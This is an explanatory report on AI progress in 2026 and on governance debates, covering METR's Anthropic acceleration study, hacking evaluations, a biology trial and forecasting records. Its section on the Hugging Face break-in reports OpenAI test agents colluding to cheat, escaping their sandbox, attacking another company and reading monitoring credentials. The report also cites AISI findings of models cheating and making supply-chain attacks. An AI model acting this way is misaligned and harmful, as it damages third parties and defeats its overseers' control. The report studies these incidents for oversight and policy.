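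METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly helps people do research and contributes less by working alone, but METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now try far more of them. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration.

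METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, data or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from the report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The study can't support that by itself, because a doubled rate of progress doesn't show that the condition of Cunningham and colleagues holds. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause, but that isn't the same as showing what would happen if computing power and staff stopped growing. AI can make a growing company progress twice as fast and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating without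 more of either.

### How certain the doubling is

METR's own conclusion is less precise than the figure of 1.9. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but some disagreed, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimates below show how much the result depends on the method.

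| Method | Rate compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all companies | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the range of 1.1 to 2.9, where 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

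Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also stresses the figure of 1.4 for all companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for it. The first is that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up. For example, if Anthropic's models now gain 19 points a year and used to gain 10, the rate has risen 1.9-fold, but if they actually used to gain 13.5, it has risen only 1.4-fold. The second is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In that case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress, and 1.9 may be nearer the truth.

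The results also apply mostly to what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can score. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that messier abilities may not be improving as quickly. But METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changed real work.

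Redaction is the largest limit on what outsiders can assess. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. Even people who saw that material could interpret much of it in several ways. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

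The report is still strong evidence that progress at Anthropic hasn't slowed, since even the lowest estimate is above 1. It is moderate evidence of a large speed-up, and weaker evidence that AI caused most of it. METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power to make a marked acceleration unlikely, but it revised that view because of the study.

### What Anthropic's staff say about their productivity

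In October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, which employees answered with emoji reactions. The Indian Express reports that the figure was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

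METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size, its wording and the detail of its questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

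Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. When Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project would say about eight. If the October average of 12 were accurate, progress would have more than doubled by both of these estimates, but would be nowhere near doubling by Anthropic's. The three conversions differ too much for the polls to settle the question.

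Thomas Kwa of METR tries to get round the problem by looking at how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and each piece of code also needs a fixed amount of thinking and discussion. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, she could at most double her output, because the other half would take as long as before. A much larger rise in output would mean that the other work was less of a bottleneck, and Kwa concludes that AI has plausibly more than doubled what researchers achieve. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. One weakness in the argument is that people may write more code for weaker ideas when coding takes less effort, which would fit the GitHub study's finding that releases rose far less than lines of code.

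### Whether Anthropic has passed a factor of two

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

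In September Anthropic still said that no sustained twofold acceleration had occurred. Its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. METR's November findings give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of two, so they don't prove Anthropic's statement wrong, but they make it hard to treat as reassuring.

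Whether Anthropic had passed the mark also depends on whether it was measuring the overall rate of progress or only AI's contribution. METR's central estimates are that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI's help, progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast, so AI itself would have multiplied the rate by about 1.6. On these estimates, the overall rate had roughly doubled, but AI's contribution was still short of a doubling. If progress is instead 2.8 times as fast, the upper end of the interval, AI alone would have multiplied the rate by about 2.1.

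Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and the policy, went further and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it.

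Nobody can measure the rate of AI progress precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold increase from a 2.03-fold one. A company that must act only after the rate has doubled can honestly report for months that it hasn't clearly reached that point. The word "sustained" allows more delay, because much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from the newest models, and there are only a few of them. A threshold that applied as soon as a doubling became plausible would have led to action earlier, at the risk of some false alarms.

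### Who can check the speed-up

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with much of METR's report. He wrote that AI is making the company's research faster, though the size of the effect is hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the danger. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy. His full reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

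McCandlish's argument is reasonable if the missing pages explain how to speed up research. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic from competitors, as he acknowledged, and the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that most information about this technology and its risks comes from the companies themselves. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence, and only after Anthropic had been using the models internally. thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the study at all and wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

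Faster research also affects how well people can supervise it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can produce more code and experiments than people can review, and that researchers who stop doing the detailed work may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Safety research may speed up less than other AI research because its results are harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. AI could also help with supervision, because agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

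Companies could share some useful measurements without revealing how to build a better model. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how the research budget is split between staff and computing power, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to evade their controls. Companies could report the more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues would add the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each laboratory and the share of technical advances that AI produces, because those figures would show most directly whether the loop of AI speeding up its own development is close to sustaining itself.

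## What tests and incidents show about danger

Faster progress in AI is dangerous only if it lets people do harm they couldn't do before, or if the models do harm that nobody asked for. The best evidence on both comes from hacking. Researchers can measure hacking in simulations, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. There is much less evidence about biological weapons, which could kill far more people.

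### A simulated attack on a company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, moving from machine to machine, to copy data from a protected database. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

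Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, except the last two rows, which come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

| Model | Complete attacks | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps |
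| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | |

With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the later version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could get through nearly all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

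Mythos Preview stood out less on short hacking exercises. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that it scored about the same as several competitors at one of the easier levels. This would be expected if the model had become slightly more reliable at each step, since small gains make a large difference over 32 steps.

The simulation is easier than a real attack. It has no security staff or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts inside the network, which a real attacker would first have to enter. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

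According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the consulting firm Booz Allen later ran a harder version of the test on 18 American and Chinese models. It used a defended network and checked the models' progress against traffic records and intrusion sensors. When Mythos started with a stolen employee password, it took control of the network on every attempt. It was also the only model to take control without a password. Booz Allen released the results alongside a new product for stopping AI attacks, so it has a commercial interest in alarming findings.

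Booz Allen's test also showed that a ranking of models may be a poor guide to danger. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points to Mythos's 80, but it rivalled Mythos when the firm gave it a harness designed for hacking. A government that restricted only the highest-scoring models would therefore miss some dangerous combinations of a lower-scoring model and good software.

### Whether Mythos was too dangerous to release

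Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the company gave a small group of organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could test the security of important software. Anthropic claimed the model was too good at finding and exploiting serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Trent's *Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the model's safety documentation, which attributes the decision to a "large increase in capabilities".

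Several well-known critics called this marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained of "purposely vague language that obscures evidence" and wondered whether Anthropic was trying to attract investment, according to *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*. LeCun called the reaction "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* (Schneier, 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier said he thought the alarm was mostly hype because many smaller models were just as capable.

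Schneier's claim was the easiest to test, and people quickly tested it. Newport collects some of the results in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. The head of Hugging Face reported that small, cheap models had recovered much of the same analysis when given the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Stanislav Fort, an AI security expert, tried eight freely available models on a FreeBSD operating system flaw that Anthropic had presented as especially impressive, and all eight found it.

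These experiments show that Anthropic's examples were weaker evidence than they looked. They don't show that the small models could have done what Mythos did, because the testers already knew which flaws to look for. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding one somewhere in a large program. Booz Allen's results fit this explanation. Every model did well on a flaw the firm had planted, but all nine frontier models it tried scored zero on a real one in a large software library. Its report also says that only Anthropic's models noticed the real flaw and only Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it, but doesn't explain how this fits with the zero scores.

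AISI's tests were the best outside check at the time, and they supported Anthropic's main point that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors at long attacks, whether or not it was ahead of the overall trend. The tests couldn't establish that the model was too dangerous to release, since that depends on how well other people defend their systems. Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity, but that doesn't show its claims were false.

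The restriction didn't keep this level of ability rare for long, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in the same month. AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, every company that builds a better general model will also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

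Developers of freely downloadable models can't monitor them or take them back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of these models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the shorter gap applied to Mythos Preview too, a comparable model would be available to download between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether downloadable models would match so large an advance. Anthropic's restriction therefore probably gave defenders a few months to repair their software, which is useful but much less so than keeping attackers from getting the ability at all.

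OpenAI gave a similar warning in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it published the full model that November. GPT-2 is a fair reason to doubt a company that calls its own product dangerous. But outsiders had no established test for the feared harm in 2019, whereas AISI could compare Mythos with years of results from other models.

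### Biology

Models do well on written questions about biology, which has led to fears that they could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The best test so far found no clear benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks resembling stages in producing a virus, randomly assigning them help from either AI models or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

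These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing a novice's chance of success or nearly tripling it.

A score that counts only full completion can also hide smaller gains. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably gave beginners modest help or none.

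The models have improved a great deal since the trial. If beginners struggle mainly with manual technique, that improvement would help them less, because a better explanation doesn't steady their hands and AI has improved fastest on work that a program can check. Newer models would help more if the problem was that the older ones gave poor advice when an experiment went wrong. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. This trial also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice.

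The trial is good evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made it possible for any amateur to make biological weapons by 2025, but it doesn't show that current models are safe. Anyone who thinks this risk justifies immediate rules has to argue from how bad the harm would be, because nobody has shown that it is likely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is better evidence than any simulation of what AI agents can do to real targets, because the agents got into a working company's systems. It began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not permitted to access the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without many of the safeguards it gives customers, to find out what the models could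 do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Some of the test's problems may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and most of the trouble came from agents working on these. On 8 July, one of them found a way to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents went on to use this message board to help each other cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports what METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

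Within four hours, the agents had a way to get the right answer to any problem without solving it. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosted data related to the test. The motive that appeared most often in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked for cheating, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

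OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

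OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found several instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team's repairs happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board.

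In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models had hacked real systems during tests. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. AISI then found that agents in one of its routine tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install).

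### Misbehaving agents or careless testing

Some people see these incidents mainly as evidence about the agents. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) that AI developers had long expected something like this and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't stop similar incidents as agents improve.

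The agents' records show that one agent noted the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another judged the attack out of bounds and stopped, then resumed after a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Training may have strengthened such behaviour. During one training run, OpenAI's models increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system, and the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it.

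The records also make the agents' behavior look less sinister. The agents were mostly trying to pass the test they had been given, though by forbidden means, and METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

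Kate Klonick, a law professor, blames OpenAI instead. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the company lowered its own safeguards, built an inadequate sandbox and then described the failure in a way that advertised its product. It quotes Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Governance Intelligence quotes the social scientist Hannes Cools as saying that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". An engineer told The Stack that the agents didn't need the connection they escaped through.

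OpenAI's later experiments support Klonick's case. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own figures, and METR and Redwood didn't check them. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards worked.

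Even safeguards that cut escapes a hundredfold may not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents. If, for example, one agent in ten would break out without safeguards and one in a thousand with them, a test with 1,200 agents would still produce about one escape. At OpenAI, a single agent was enough to start the message board. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about, so Klonick's remark that someone "left the door open" is incomplete.

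The spread of incidents across several organisations could mean that capable agents everywhere have the same tendency, or that everyone tests them carelessly. AISI has some evidence that helps distinguish between these explanations. It gave five models hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended solution, and all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Broken tasks can't explain the cheating, although most cheating is far less serious than attacking another company.

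This behaviour doesn't seem to be disappearing in newer models. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests with OpenAI's anti-hacking filters switched off. This again favours Klonick's argument, because customers don't get the model without those filters.

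According to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself concluded that the failure was as much about alignment (how closely a model's behaviour follows what its developers intend) as about security. That seems right, since agents do break rules to finish a task, and ordinary precautions would probably have stopped them this time. It is still unclear whether precautions can keep up as agents get better at evading them.

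### What each explanation means for the law

If careless testing was the main problem, AI companies need the kind of rules other hazardous businesses have. Klonick wants security standards for internal tests and independent audits of how companies contain their models. These would be worth having even if AI never improved again. She thinks a legal duty to build a kill switch, a means of shutting a model down quickly, addresses the wrong problem. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June but its staff chose not to, which supports her view. A rule about when staff must stop a test would have been more useful. OpenAI has since adopted one for its most severe alerts, which requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

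If nobody knows how to make agents stay within their limits, good procedures only reduce the number of escapes. That favours slower development until researchers understand the cause. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, wants companies either to slow down or to pause until their security and safety work has caught up. The same uncertainty favours investigations that go much deeper than inspecting the sandbox. METR has asked for independent researchers to be allowed to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

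Some rules make sense under either explanation. Toner and Klonick disagree about what went wrong, but both want companies to report serious incidents and outsiders to oversee how companies use models internally. Toner notes that the public learned of the break-in only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. She suggests running the usual pre-release safety tests on a company's best internal model every few months, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. Klonick and Marcus both want companies to be liable for damage to third parties, which would give companies a reason to take more care whether the fault lay with the agents or the sandbox.

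Restricting access to models with strong hacking skills is a harder case, because defenders need them too. When Hugging Face was under attack, it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Booz Allen proposes giving vetted defenders access to the same abilities they must defend against. Project Glasswing did this on a small scale, and Anthropic alone chose who got access.

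## Whose forecasts have held up

Most of the harms that people want AI laws to prevent haven't happened yet, so lawmakers have to rely partly on forecasts. Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check, and both sides have made bad ones.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't simply right or wrong, whatever happens. The usual way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

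score = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.3% chance to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. AI experts gave it an 8.6% chance, which scores about 0.84.

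Squaring the difference rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what she reports, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes, which makes the first term zero. The last term is also why scores are comparable only on the same questions. Someone who correctly gives events a 70% chance will still average 0.21, because the outcomes are uncertain. *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, on the blog Entropic Thoughts, reports that its author came 17th out of 1,002 people in one tournament with a score of 0.20, and 17th out of 378 in another with 0.23.

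One terrible score also proves little. If a forecaster's 2.3% estimates are well judged, about one such event in 43 will still happen.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The olympiad question came from a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

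| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Test scores tend to rise together, so these four misses count less against the forecasters than four independent ones would. But general skepticism about technology doesn't explain them, because the same people were much too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median estimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

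Some sceptics made the same mistake in public. Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Its complaint that such systems are unreliable has held up better than the claim in its title. Marcus had also noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. The blogger Scott Alexander predicted that larger models would answer such questions correctly, and GPT-4 did.

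People who measure AI for a living have also underestimated its pace. On 14 January 2026, a researcher now at METR forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), the researcher called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR later estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours. The January forecast was therefore too low, but the revised one now looks too high, unless a model released since September has more than doubled Astra's horizon.

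### Forecasts that were too fast

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the share closer to 50%, according to an opinion column in Townhall that uses the prediction to argue against regulation.

Amodei was wrong about programming as a whole. He has a better case if only code at AI companies counts. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. But that was eight months after his deadline, at a company that sells a coding agent, and the share may still have been below 90%.

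The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of AI's effect, because Amodei's prediction can come true for a developer who ships only a little more software. The GitHub developers whose lines of code rose 17-fold made only 30% more releases. If they still typed as much themselves as before, AI wrote 94% of their code.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was more careful and much more detailed. In it, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they start to speed up AI research. They pass human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened.

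| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. By July, with more data, they had revised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, including the prediction that agents would impress in demonstrations but bungle everyday tasks.

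Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, but they didn't choose the most flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the original 65% to 75%, or to 84% with the median. The result for time horizons also depends on whether progress is compared with their 2025 model or with the graph they published, which had the wrong curve. The 80% horizon grew almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of the model, but only 66% as fast as the curve on the graph.

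The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark would rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. Many other forecasters were also too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts of around 90% for the end of 2025, when the best score was about 80%. Epoch's analyst doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, but OpenAI's audit suggests that a model could hardly score above 84% legitimately. The miss is therefore weak evidence that AI progress was slow. In the same survey, forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

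### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because Kokotajlo had made a similar forecast before. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI would develop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander calls that account a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

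Alexander volunteered on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he does list Kokotajlo's misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. That forecast was about how people would use the technology, and predicting that is a different skill from predicting what the technology can do. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, also thinks the scenario has held up surprisingly well.

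One success like this is less impressive if many people tried. If 200 people each write a scenario, and each has a 2% chance of being roughly right by luck, there is a 98% chance that at least one will be, and people will quote that one. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo because readers had singled him out before they knew how it would turn out. So far, his and his colleagues' forecasts have been right about the direction of progress but too fast by a quarter to a third.

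### What forecasters expect now

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, regularly updates its forecasts, which have moved a lot. One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

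The team originally based this forecast on METR's time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median was around 2030.

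They calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. That would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged this measure to be behind the scenario in February. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, nearly as bad as the superforecasters' score on the olympiad.

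Because the model had failed, they tried several other methods.

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July to December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
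| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. Most depend on Anthropic's data or its employees' self-reports, and METR itself thought the true acceleration might be as low as 1.3. Naam thinks *AI 2027*, like the benchmark trends, greatly overstates what AI can do in real work.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people who changed their minds after METR's report should have done so months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. He also quotes Lifland's fear that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, which will be fairly easy to check by the end of 2027.

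Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the dates listed on 26 July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In June the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

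| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | One system that passes a modest Turing test, does well in school mathematics and masters an old Atari game | August 2028 |
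| Metaculus, July | One system that passes a long, adversarial Turing test and can assemble a model car, among other things | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters, spring | AI better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Institute's experts, spring | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

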